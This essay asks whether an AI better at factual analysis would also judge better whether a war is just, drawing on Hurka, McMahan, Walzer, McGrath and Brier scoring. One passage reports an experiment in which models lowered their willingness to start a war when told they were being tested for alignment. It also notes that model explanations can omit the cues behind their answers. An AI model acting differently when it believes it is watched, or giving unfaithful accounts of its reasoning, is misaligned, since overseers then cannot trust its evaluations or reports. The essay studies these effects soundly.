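# Whether an AI that is better at factual analysis would also judge better if a war is just

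## What it takes to judge that a war is just

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Judging a war by this theory depends partly on facts, such as who attacked whom, what an enemy is planning, and how many people the war will kill. Intelligence services already use artificial intelligence (AI) for such questions, and AI systems may come to answer them more accurately than any official or soldier. It is a separate and harder question whether those systems would also be better at judging if a war is just.

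Suppose a government orders its army to invade a neighbouring state, and ministers announce that the state was about to attack. An AI in the defence ministry has analysed the satellite images, the intercepted messages and the movements of fuel and medical supplies. Its estimates have been more accurate than those of the best officers for several years, so it has analytic superiority, meaning that it is reliably better than the best human judges at finding, weighing and forecasting facts. The ministry also asks it whether the war is just, and it answers that it is. An officer who doubts the order trusts the AI's count of tanks. Does she have the same reason to trust its verdict on the war?

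### The criteria, and the two kinds of question in them

Philosophers distinguish the moral and legal standards for starting or joining a war, *jus ad bellum*, from the standards for fighting it, *jus in bello*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the six usual ad bellum criteria. The war must have a just cause, meaning a wrong, such as an armed attack, that justifies going to war. A legitimate authority must wage it. The intention must be right, so that the just cause is not a pretext. The war must have a reasonable prospect of achieving its just aim. It must be proportionate, meaning that the harm of the war as a whole is not excessive relative to the relevant good it does. It must also be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful option would achieve the same end.

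Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) gives two reasons why proportionality is hard to apply. The empirical assessments are complex and controversial, and the condition itself can be formulated in several ways, which have different implications "even given an agreed-on set of facts". This suggests a way to sort the questions: if two people could agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about the answer, their disagreement is evaluative. The table sorts three of the criteria this way. Last resort could be a fourth, but Hurka treats it as a comparison between the proportionality of war and that of each alternative.

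| Criterion | Factual questions | Evaluative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Has an armed attack happened, or is one about to? Who ordered it? Is a government killing its own people, and on what scale? | Which wrongs are grave enough to justify war? Does a threat that may arise years from now count? |
| Proportionality | How many people will the war kill, and who are they? What would happen without it? | Which benefits count? How much does an enemy soldier's death weigh against a civilian's? |
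| Prospect of success | How likely is the war to achieve its aim? | What counts as success? How low a chance is too low, given what surrender would mean? |

One dispute about just cause concerns Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. How close Iraq was to a bomb is a factual question, and a better analyst would answer it better. But Hurka observes that the raid was wrong if weapons that a state may use in future are not a sufficient ground for force. Someone who accepts preventive war (war against a threat that may arise later, as opposed to pre-emptive war against an attack about to happen) could accept the same estimate and approve of the raid. Philosophers also dispute what makes a cause just. On one account in *Just War*, a 2007 encyclopedia entry, it depends on whether the people attacked are responsible for sufficiently serious wrongs.

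In an example from Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), a war to remove a dictator will kill 10,000 of the country's civilians, but he will kill 100,000 if he stays in power. The war therefore saves 90,000 lives net, and both figures are forecasts. Deciding which other effects count, and how much, requires value judgments. Hurka denies that ending a recession can count in a war's favour, though the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this exclusion is probably right in practice but doubtful in principle, since economic progress also saves lives. Hurka finds that, on most views, an enemy soldier's death counts for much less than an enemy civilian's when a state decides whether to go to war, but there is no settled figure for how much less.

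Discounting the deaths of enemy soldiers can change whether a war is judged to be just. Suppose a war will kill 4,000 civilians and 20,000 enemy soldiers and will save 15,000 civilians. If every death counts equally, the war kills 24,000 people to save 15,000. If a soldier's death counts a fifth as much as a civilian's, the deaths are equivalent to 8,000 civilian deaths, well below the 15,000 saved. Both calculations use the same forecast, and nobody could work out which weight to use by improving it.

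Judging prospect of success takes values as well as a probability estimate, though it looks like the most factual of the three. Hurka treats it as part of proportionality because, if a war has only a small chance of achieving its aim, its expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is too great for its expected good. A forecaster who puts the chance of victory at 15 per cent has not established whether that chance is "reasonable". A state with a very low chance may permissibly fight if every other option is worse, according to the Stanford entry, and ranking the options requires value judgements.

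Skill at factual analysis does have a moral benefit of its own. Hurka distinguishes objective proportionality, which depends on a war's actual effects, from subjective proportionality, which depends on its likely effects given the evidence available at the time. A war can meet one standard and fail the other. Better forecasts should make the two agree more often, so that fewer well-meaning leaders start wars that turn out to be ruinous.

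### Why soldiers defer to the state

The split between facts and values matters most to people who must act on someone else's judgment. A soldier rarely knows what the cabinet knows, and this is an old reason for obeying. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, thought that a king deciding alone would make mistakes, and wanted war declared only on the opinion of the many and of the wise and reliable. As Estlund reconstructs the argument in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), a declaration reached this way is most citizens' best evidence that the war is just. Vitoria added that a prince cannot always give his subjects his reasons, and that a state would be in grave peril if its soldiers would serve only once convinced that the war was just. Estlund doubts that any real government deliberates so reliably. He argues instead that soldiers have a duty to obey when a suitable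 democracy has made a fair and honest effort to get the answer right, even if it fails.

Vitoria's reason is about knowledge, which could mean knowledge of the facts or of morality. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert for the bioethics podcast episode *#13 Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes impure from pure moral deference. A student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst defers impurely, because the professor knows more about what each of them did. A man defers purely if he has all the information about factory farming that his wife has, sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and gives it up only because she tells him it is immoral. He takes her to be the better judge of morality as such. McGrath thinks that nothing in principle rules out pure deference, but it strikes people as odd, and she thinks it is hard to know whom to defer to.

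A soldier who obeys because the government has secret intelligence defers impurely, relying on its knowledge of the facts rather than its moral judgment. If an AI knew at least as much as the government and disagreed with it, the soldier would have less reason to obey on those grounds. For example, if the AI has seen everything the ministers have and puts the chance of an enemy attack at 3 per cent while they call it certain, they can no longer claim to know the facts better. But secret intelligence never gave the government much advantage in judging whether a danger five years off can justify killing people now, so the AI's knowledge takes little away from the government on that question. The soldier would need a separate reason to think the AI a good moral judge before giving weight to its answer.

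### How AI could enter a decision to go to war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect whether a state goes to war. The first is automated self-defence, in which a system both works out a response and carries it out. Two states' autonomous underwater vehicles might escalate an encounter that neither government wanted, or software might respond to a cyberattack in a way that starts a war. The second is decision-support software, which gives predictions or recommendations to people who make the final decision. The AI in the defence ministry is of this kind.

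The value judgments enter at different points on the two routes. With automated self-defence, people have to make them in advance, when they decide what sort of event should trigger force. The machine then only has to determine, very quickly, whether such an event has occurred, but it can get that wrong. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by Deeks in which an autonomous system's failure to decipher a warning shot contributes to a war. A decision-support system can instead combine facts and values in one line of output. "Intervention recommended" depends on both a forecast of deaths and a view about which deaths matter, and the minister who reads it may not notice that it includes a value judgment.

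Erskine and Miller admit that direct use of AI in decisions on whether to go to war is still speculative, though they call it imminent and inevitable. They add that AI already contributes indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis, and that contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested predictive systems of this type. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to open their models to US defence or national security work. A leader might get more than one machine verdict, because each of the 18 US intelligence organisations could run its own systems and reach its own conclusions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but international rules on military AI have mostly concerned weapons and hardly cover advice on whether to fight.

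Erskine and Miller worry most about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to what a computer tells them. They argue that fluent language models may make it worse, because users mistake a statistical prediction of the next symbol for reasoned or even ethical deliberation. Their argument shows less about accuracy than it seems to, because how a system produces an estimate does not determine how often the estimate is right, and people can check many estimates about war against later events. The warning has more force for verdicts that nobody can check.

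### Scoring forecasts, and the lack of a score for moral verdicts

The usual check on probability forecasts is the Brier score. The meteorologist Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In its common form, the score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

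Say an analyst answers three questions before a war:

- She gives 80 per cent to an invasion within a month, and it comes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- She gives 30 per cent to the fall of the capital in the month after that, and the capital holds: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
- She gives 60 per cent to a ceasefire by the end of the year, and there is none: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Her score is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.16. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. A colleague who leaned the same way as she did each time, but with total certainty, would have scored 0, 0 and 1. His one confident mistake would have made his average 0.33, which is worse than the score for always answering 50 per cent.

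The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, she should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when she states what she believes. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the scale used here). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew that total in advance and said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the scale used here). Forecasting contests now use the same kind of score to compare AI systems with people.

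All of this needs an outcome, o, that people can observe whatever theory they hold. "The war was just" never resolves to 1 or 0. McGrath herself draws the contrast with weather forecasters. To find out which forecaster is reliable, a person can go outside and see whether it rains. To choose between Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, she has to use her own moral judgment, and if that is poor she will probably choose badly. McGrath calls this a difference of degree, not of kind. Unrest in a society may be evidence that the society is unjust, and if one person has repeatedly come to accept another's moral views after reflection, that is some reason to trust the other on their next dispute (Pierson and Gibert quote her on this). But such evidence accumulates slowly, takes moral judgment to interpret, and falls far short of a score over several hundred questions.

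Parts of a moral verdict can still be checked against what happens. If an AI calls a war proportionate because it forecasts 10,000 deaths, and 200,000 people die, the forecast no longer supports the verdict. But an accurate forecast would not settle whether 10,000 deaths were too many. Some of the relevant facts can't be checked either. Once a war has removed Hurka's dictator, nobody can confirm that he would have killed 100,000 civilians.

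## Just cause: whether better fact-finding brings better moral judgment

An officer who trusts an AI's count of enemy tanks needs a further argument before she trusts its verdict that the war has a just cause. The obvious one goes like this:

1. The AI is better than any human judge at establishing the facts that bear on just cause.
2. People misjudge just cause only because they have the facts wrong, or because fear, grievance or loyalty to their own side distorts their judgment.
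3. The AI is free of those distortions, or at least has them to a lesser degree.
4. So the AI judges better than people whether a war has a just cause.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, since the AI would make fewer errors of every kind. Premise 1 restates analytic superiority, so we can grant it for the sake of argument. The problem is the word "only" in premise 2, because a calm and impartial person who knows every fact could still be wrong about what justifies a war.

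### What better facts would settle

Many disputes about just cause are largely factual. In April 1988 US forces destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft after a mine had badly damaged an American warship. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, recounts that the International Court of Justice later attributed the mine to "an unidentified agency". An analyst who traced the mine would have removed one of the main doubts about the American claim to self-defence.

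Under the UN Charter, a state may use force without the Security Council's authorisation only in self-defence against an armed attack. Force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. The state need not have tried the alternatives if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Roscini thinks AI could help with that forecast. Predictive models could use past conflicts, diplomatic messages and military capabilities to estimate whether a tense situation will turn into an attack, and simulations could show whether a response short of force would be enough.

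A model could also estimate whether an attack that has stopped will start again, much as some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. This can be important to the legal case, because a state that responds after a pause has to show that the danger is still there. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that force against Nicaragua was necessary to defend El Salvador, partly because the United States began its measures months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the main rebel offensive.

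The case for premise 3 is also easy to see. People who decide on war may have lost relatives to the enemy, or may lose office if they look weak, while a model has no such personal stakes. Renic, whom Roscini quotes, calls human decision makers "prideful and vengeful" and adds that they sometimes underreact.

Roscini doubts, however, that anyone could translate a notion as context-dependent as "reasonably available" into computer code. He also holds that AI systems cannot understand the meaning of concepts. The coding objection applies to software written as a tree of yes-or-no decisions. It is weaker against language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and can apply "reasonable" to a new case without a programmer's definition. But lawyers themselves disagree about the concepts. The Court counts a use of force as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious enough,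 whereas the United States counts any use of force. So even if an AI proved that Iran laid the mine, lawyers could still dispute whether one mine, which killed nobody and did not sink the ship, entitled the United States to respond with force.

### Whether a model is impartial

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that language models might be fairer judges than people. The argument starts from the philosopher John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no class or nationality and has learned from the writing of people in very many social positions. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere". In a dispute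 over a war, it would have learned from both sides' accounts without belonging to either.

The strongest criticism of Neuman's proposal comes from Neuman, who points out that at least four processes could produce nearly the same impartial-sounding answers. The model might really reason without regard to identity. It might average the opinions in its training data, or reproduce the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that data. Or developers might have rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion in post-training, the stage at which they shape how a trained model answers.

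To tell them apart, Neuman proposes describing invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and then giving the same circumstances to familiar groups. If the model's decision changes, it is responding to the names. Researchers could test judgments about war the same way, by describing an invasion between two invented states and then restoring the real names. National bias in models has also been measured in other ways. Neuman sets out a research programme but has no results yet. He also warns that a model's apparent impartiality may depend on its having nothing at stake, which could change once it works as an agent with lasting goals inside an organisation. This warning would apply to agents working in a defence ministry.

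Even a model that passed every such test would need more than impartiality to decide which principle to apply. As Neuman notes, the economist John Harsanyi, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he gave them an equal chance of being anyone and had them maximise their expected welfare. They therefore choose utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total welfare, while Rawls's choosers give priority to the worst off. Both groups are impartial, but they may well disagree about an intervention that would help most of a country's people and ruin a small, already wretched minority.

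Some evidence suggests that models give loyalty less weight than people do. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. An earlier survey had put the same scenarios to a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly than the Americans did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the Americans' ratings.

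The models' weak loyalty supports premise 3 only if loyalty distorts moral judgment, rather than being a value the models lack. Many people think a soldier owes more to her compatriots than to strangers, and they would not accept that ignoring this duty makes someone a better judge. Deciding who is right takes moral judgment, so we can't use the finding to show that the models have better moral judgment. Kirgis also found that models from the same developer tended to cluster. If greater ability led every model towards the moral truth, we would expect the most capable ones to converge, whoever built them. The clustering is only a hint that it doesn't, because the models date from 2023 to early 2025 and none of the scenarios is about war.

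### A preventive war with every fact stipulated

Premise 2 implies that people who agree on the facts, and are not biased, will agree on the verdict. One way to test it is to stipulate the facts. Two neighbouring states are rivals, and everyone in the dispute accepts the following:

- The rival is building a missile force that will be ready in four years.
- It has not decided to attack, and nobody there has orders to prepare an attack.
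- Once the missiles are ready, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will attack within ten years.
- A war now would remove the missiles for good. Talks, sanctions and better defences would all fail.
- A war now would do less harm overall than waiting is expected to do.

Given the last item, the dispute is only about whether the rival has done, or is doing, anything that justifies war against it, not about weighing harms against goods.

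Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, would have rejected this war. In a passage that Roscini quotes, he allows war in defence of life only when the danger is "immediate and certain, not when it is merely assumed". Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern book on the subject, is more permissive. Walzer accepts a first strike if the enemy has shown an intent to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the threatened state waited. He thinks Israel's first strike in 1967 met this standard. The rival in the example has formed no such intent, so Walzer would probably reject this war too. If the rival had resolved to attack in 14 months and were mobilising, Walzer's conditions would seem to be met, but the danger would still not be immediate in Grotius's sense.

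A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would have approved of the war from the start because it does less harm than waiting. For the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a just cause depends on whether the people attacked are responsible for a serious enough wrong. People who share his view could still disagree about whether building missiles that nobody has decided to use is a wrong. All of these people have the same list of facts, and none of them needs a better estimate to reach a judgment.

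The example also exposes a disagreement about why it matters that an attack is imminent. Roscini treats imminence as an indicator of necessity, because if an attack is about to happen, there is no time to try anything else. If imminence mattered only for that reason, a good enough forecaster would make it redundant by establishing four years ahead that nothing short of war will work. Roscini, however, holds that force against a merely possible attack has no basis in the Charter or in the general practice of states, and that even force against an imminent one remains legally debated. Someone else may think that imminence matters in its own right, because people who have not begun to attack have done nothing to lose their claim not to be killed. While nobody could see four years ahead, the two views of imminence led to the same judgment in most cases. With a superhuman forecaster they lead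 to different judgments, and the forecaster's accuracy gives no reason to prefer either view.

Defenders of premise 2 can fairly reply that opponents of preventive war may be relying on a fact that the list leaves out. Perhaps these opponents expect that if states accepted such wars as legitimate, there would be many more of them, most started on bad evidence. That is also a forecast, and an AI might make it better than anyone. If it turned out to be false, some opponents would change their minds, but not those who think that the rival's people have not yet forfeited any rights. The disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, because one side may be reasoning badly. An AI might usefully catch a contradiction in someone's position, but several of the positions above look consistent.

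Humanitarian intervention, meaning war to stop a government from abusing its own people, also raises a moral question that the facts don't settle. An AI might establish from satellite images and intercepted orders that a government is massacring a minority. Walzer thinks such a massacre can justify an invasion by a foreign army. Others hold that no state may invade another for this purpose without the Security Council's permission, however terrible the massacre.

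Whether a forecast helps someone judge a case of regime change depends on whether they think regime change can ever be justified. Roscini cites Gardham's doubts that overthrowing an aggressor's government could ever be a proportionate act of self-defence. O'Meara allows it in very rare cases where nothing else would achieve the defensive aim. A better forecaster could tell O'Meara whether a given war is one of those cases, but the forecast would not change the judgment of someone who rules out regime change altogether.

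### Why the verdict is hard to check

Premise 2 is false as it stands, but the AI's defenders can make a weaker claim. They can argue that if the AI's standard of just cause is not much worse than ours, its better grasp of the facts will still lead it to better judgments.

Some made-up figures show how this would work. Suppose there is a correct standard, and that a verdict is right only if the judge has both the facts and the standard right. An official gets the facts right in 70 per cent of cases and the standard right in 80 per cent. If the two are independent, she is fully right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases. An AI that gets the facts right 95 per cent of the time and has an equally good standard is right in 76 per cent. It still does better than her as long as its standard is right in more than 0.56 ÷ 0.95, or about 59 per cent, of cases. So better facts can make up for a good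 deal of moral error. (The sum ignores lucky cases in which two errors cancel out.)

This seems to me the right form of the argument, but it depends on a number nobody has. We can estimate the 95 per cent from later events, but we have no comparable way to find out whether the AI's standard is right 80 per cent of the time or 40.

The difficulty also affects how developers train models. They can train a model intensively wherever a computer can mark its answers, as in coding and mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The evaluation nonprofit METR found a similar gap in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot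 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap between models and people at scoring philosophical arguments may narrow, as other gaps have. But a test whose answer key consists of human scores can show only that a model has caught up with human judges, not that it has overtaken them, because the model would lose marks wherever it judged better than they did.

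An experiment on war decisions shows that a model's verdict can depend only loosely on the facts it is given. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, that they led a country and were deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Analysts' forecasts rated the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as low or high. Each model saw all 32 combinations ten times and rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

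That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but adding it made civilian victims the largest factor for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The forecasts were identical in both conditions, so the change came from how the models weighed them.

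The scenario mentions no wrong by the other country, so on most accounts of just cause the answer should be close to zero in all 32 cases, even when the chance of success is high. But Chupilkin asked about willingness to fight, and a model playing a national leader might answer differently if asked whether the war was just.

### What a better moral judge would be better at

The argument so far depends on there being a correct standard of just cause. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one, and the inference is stronger on some views than on others.

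If there are moral facts, an AI can be right or wrong about just cause, as it can about tanks. If the relevant fact is whether fighting leaves people better off than not fighting, then just cause is a matter of forecasting, and the AI keeps almost all of its advantage. But this is the consequentialist's position in the dispute about preventive war, and no forecast can show that it is correct. Others who believe in moral facts think people discover them by reasoning, much as they discover mathematical truths. In that case, an AI's mathematical ability is some evidence that it would judge just cause well. The evidence is limited because mathematicians can agree on their axioms and have a computer check each step, while Grotius and the consequentialist disagree about which premises to start from.

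Perhaps people construct morality by agreement instead, so a just cause is whatever they would accept as one under fair conditions. An AI could be very good at working this out. Customary international law is a partial model, since it depends on what states do and what they regard as law. An AI that had read every diplomatic note might know this better than any lawyer. But someone has to decide which conditions are fair, and Rawls and Harsanyi gave different answers. If only actual agreement counts, an AI can predict whether people would agree but cannot agree for them. Neuman similarly argues that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

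According to expressivists, a person who calls a war just is expressing an attitude towards it, such as approval, rather than reporting a fact. If they are right, an AI can't be more accurate about whether a war is just in the way it can be more accurate about how many tanks an army has. It can still be better informed and more consistent, and people who value those qualities may think better of its verdicts. But an officer who abhors preventive war has little reason to change her attitude just because developers trained a well-informed AI to express a different one.

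### Fluent argument and misplaced trust

Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may mistake a model's fluent output for ethical deliberation. Their warning rests on the strong claim that language models only appear to deliberate, exercise judgment and criticise themselves. In their view, the models do not even make mistakes, because they always make things up, even when the result happens to match reality.

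The claim that AI models only imitate reasoning is hard to sustain as a description of what they could do by the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, with a proof that a computer has checked step by step. The models could not have copied this result from their training data, because nobody had found it before. If an imitation of reasoning can produce new and valid proofs, calling it an imitation does not help a minister judge whether its conclusions are sound.

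The same models are less reliable than this record suggests. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 of them simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Most errors were in visual perception, which is a reason for some caution about premise 1 when the evidence is a satellite image.

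A narrower version of the warning still holds. A computer can check the proof, but there is no comparable way to check a well-written argument that a war is just. The argument may also omit what produced the verdict, since earlier research that Chupilkin cites found that models' explanations can leave out cues that affected their answers. A minister could read a careful essay on just cause without learning that its verdict depended on one sentence in the instructions.

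Years of accurate tank counts should make the officer much more confident in the AI's tank counts. They are evidence of good moral judgment only if systems with good moral judgment are more likely than others to have such a record. Suppose she is initially 50 per cent confident that the AI has good moral judgment, and thinks that 90 per cent of systems with good moral judgment would have a record this strong, compared with 80 per cent of those without it. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in its moral judgment should rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The 90 and 80 per cent figures should be close together if developers can give the same forecasting skill to systems with quite different values.

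She might look for better evidence in the AI's arguments. McGrath allowed that having repeatedly come to agree with someone's moral views is some reason to trust them next time. That evidence is weaker with an AI, because a system that writes very persuasively might persuade her whether or not it was right. It is safer for her to use the arguments without deferring to the AI, by checking whether each step convinces her and whether she can find a good reply.

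Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders who imagine a machine has deliberated may feel that it shares the blame for the war, and so let themselves "off the moral hook". This danger exists whether or not models really reason, since a minister who starts a war on the advice of a brilliant human analyst is still responsible for it.

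## Proportionality and prospect of success: what forecasts decide and what they leave to values

Judging whether a war is proportionate depends on forecasts much more than judging whether it has a just cause. An AI that is better at factual analysis would therefore help more with proportionality, but its estimates would not settle which of the war's effects count or how much weight each should get.

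### Which goods and harms count

The simplest view of proportionality weighs all the good a war does against all the harm. Hurka attributes this view to James Turner Johnson, who requires the total good to outweigh the total evil. Douglas Lackey is more permissive and would accept a war for a just cause unless it does a great deal more harm than good. Hurka thinks both are wrong to count every kind of good, and he counts only some kinds.

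Some goods on Hurka's list, such as defeating aggression or stopping a genocide, can justify a war by themselves. Others, such as disarming the aggressor, deterring future aggressors and ending lesser abuses, can only add to a case that already exists. Hurka thinks most people would have condemned a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But the Taliban also harboured terrorists, which gave other states a just cause, and the benefit to Afghan women then counted in the war's favour. The Falklands are remote and few people live there, so Britain's war for them in 1982 may have been proportionate only because it deterred other aggressors.

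Whether a benefit counts also depends on how the war produces it. The Gulf War of 1991 helped make possible the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians by bringing Arab and Western states together in the coalition against Iraq. *Proportionality and Necessity* suggests that a lasting peace from this source would not have counted, because it would have come from a means of fighting the war and not from freeing Kuwait. If the 2003 Iraq War had led to the same peace by ending Iraq's payments to the families of suicide bombers, the peace would have counted, since ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim. So even if an AI correctly forecast a peace settlement, someone would need a moral rule to decide whether to count it.

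By contrast, almost every kind of harm counts against a war, including economic damage, even though Hurka gives a war no credit for ending a recession. The difficult cases are harms that also depend on someone else's wrongdoing. Critics of the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s said the sanctions had killed 500,000 children. Defenders replied that Saddam Hussein could have prevented the deaths and was responsible for them. According to Hurka, the sanctions may have been entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on how much another person's wrongdoing reduces one's own responsibility.

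Hurka finds no decisive argument for any particular reduction in responsibility, but he rejects reducing it to zero. If an enemy's wrongdoing removed all responsibility from the other side, no war with a just cause could be disproportionate, because the enemy is always wrong to resist it. Defending Czechoslovakia against the Soviet invasion of 1968 would then have been proportionate even if NATO had known that a nuclear war would follow.

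### How much each death weighs

Hurka discounts the deaths of enemy soldiers because volunteers, like boxers entering a ring, have accepted that their opponents may harm them. This reasoning fits conscripts less well. On a strict view, their deaths are discounted just as much, because they could have fled or gone to prison instead. On a more lenient view, a soldier's death counts for more the less freely he enlisted. A war like the one for the Falklands might then be proportionate if the enemy soldiers were volunteers but disproportionate if they were conscripts.

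McMahan (2024), in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, starts from responsibility instead of consent. Someone who wrongly threatens others can become liable to defensive harm, meaning that he loses his right against it, and harm to liable people does not count in assessing proportionality. McMahan assumes that each Russian soldier fighting in Ukraine is liable to be killed. On that assumption, no number of Russian military deaths can make Ukraine's defence disproportionate.

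McMahan has also argued that numbers can matter when the attackers are barely to blame. In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, he imagines a thousand people who each threaten the same victim through bad luck, like a careful driver whose car goes out of control. Killing one of them in self-defence may be permissible, but he finds it implausible that the victim may kill all thousand. Frances Kamm compares the victim with each attacker separately, which seems to set no limit on how many the victim may kill. David Rodin thinks the combined harm can be too great an evil even if every attacker is liable. McMahan proposes a further test based on both the number of attackers and how responsible each one is. On this view, the deaths of very many deceived or coerced conscripts could count against going to war, especially over something small.

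Theorists also disagree about how much weight a state may give its own people. Hurka lets a government give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, though he thinks this preference should be smaller than in trade policy, which doesn't involve killing. Paul Christopher gives the two groups equal weight. Hurka weighs the lives of a state's own soldiers against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one, but he offers this as a direct intuition that no deeper principle supports.

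Political independence is even harder to weigh because it cannot be counted in lives. Richard Norman and David Rodin imagine an invader who wants only to replace the government and will kill only people who resist. A person may not kill someone merely for stopping her from voting, so they conclude that a nation may not kill to defend purely political rights. Hurka replies that an invasion differs from the voting case in three ways: it takes political rights from millions of people for many years, it comes with a threat to kill anyone who resists, and it violates something like a home. He thinks these differences together justify killing, but they do not settle how many lives may be taken to defend independence.

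### Two judges with the same forecast

Suppose an AI forecasts that if an invaded state fights, it will have a 60 per cent chance of keeping its independence, and 30,000 people will die, 15,000 of them invading soldiers. The AI also forecasts that if the state surrenders, it will lose its independence and the occupiers will kill 4,000 people. Two judges, Anna and Ben, accept every figure and agree that independence is worth 30,000 lives. Anna counts every death equally. Ben follows McMahan's view of Russian soldiers and leaves out the invading soldiers' deaths.

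| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from fighting (0.6 × 30,000) | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Deaths counted if the state fights | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths if it surrenders | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Net cost of fighting | 26,000 | 11,000 |
| Verdict | Disproportionate | Proportionate |

Someone who counts an invader's death as a fraction of any other death would agree with Ben as long as that fraction was below about 47 per cent. At 47 per cent, the deaths of the 15,000 invaders would add about 7,000 to Ben's total of 11,000, making it equal to the expected gain of 18,000.

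With the deaths held fixed, each judge requires a minimum chance of success. For Anna it is 26,000 ÷ 30,000, or about 87 per cent, and for Ben it is 11,000 ÷ 30,000, or about 37 per cent. Below 37 per cent, both say the state should not fight, and above 87 per cent, both find the war proportionate. Between those figures they disagree, however accurate the forecast is.

A better forecast can therefore settle the dispute by moving the estimate out of this range. If the 60 per cent came from officials and a more accurate AI put the chance at 25 per cent, Anna and Ben would both reject the war. If the AI put it at 70 per cent, they would still disagree. A new estimate of the deaths could also lead them to agree. If fighting would kill only 18,000 people, half of them invaders, the net cost would be 14,000 for Anna and 5,000 for Ben, and both would approve of the war at a 60 per cent chance.

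Good forecasters also give probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent when the evidence allows it, so greater accuracy should move some cases out of the disputed range. If the AI could be certain that the state would keep its independence, even Anna would approve, since 30,000 is more than 26,000. But this depends on the value the judges put on independence. If both valued it at 20,000 lives, Ben would need a 55 per cent chance of success and Anna an impossible 130 per cent, so they would disagree even about a war that was certain to succeed.

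### Whether independence has a price in lives

Many people would object to the example even before the arithmetic, because it measures the value of independence in lives. Finlay (2025), in *Ukraine must not capitulate to a forced deal with Russia*, makes this case for Ukraine. Philosophers usually compare a defensive war to fighting off a murderer, which suggests that its purpose is to save lives. Finlay thinks resisting enslavement is a better comparison, because an enslaver's power to kill at will wrongs the people under it even if he never uses it. If Russia controlled Ukraine, many people would escape torture and arbitrary killing, but everyone would live under the threat of them. Finlay concludes that the war protects tens of millions of people from domination, and that the losses it could justify are "nearly limitless".

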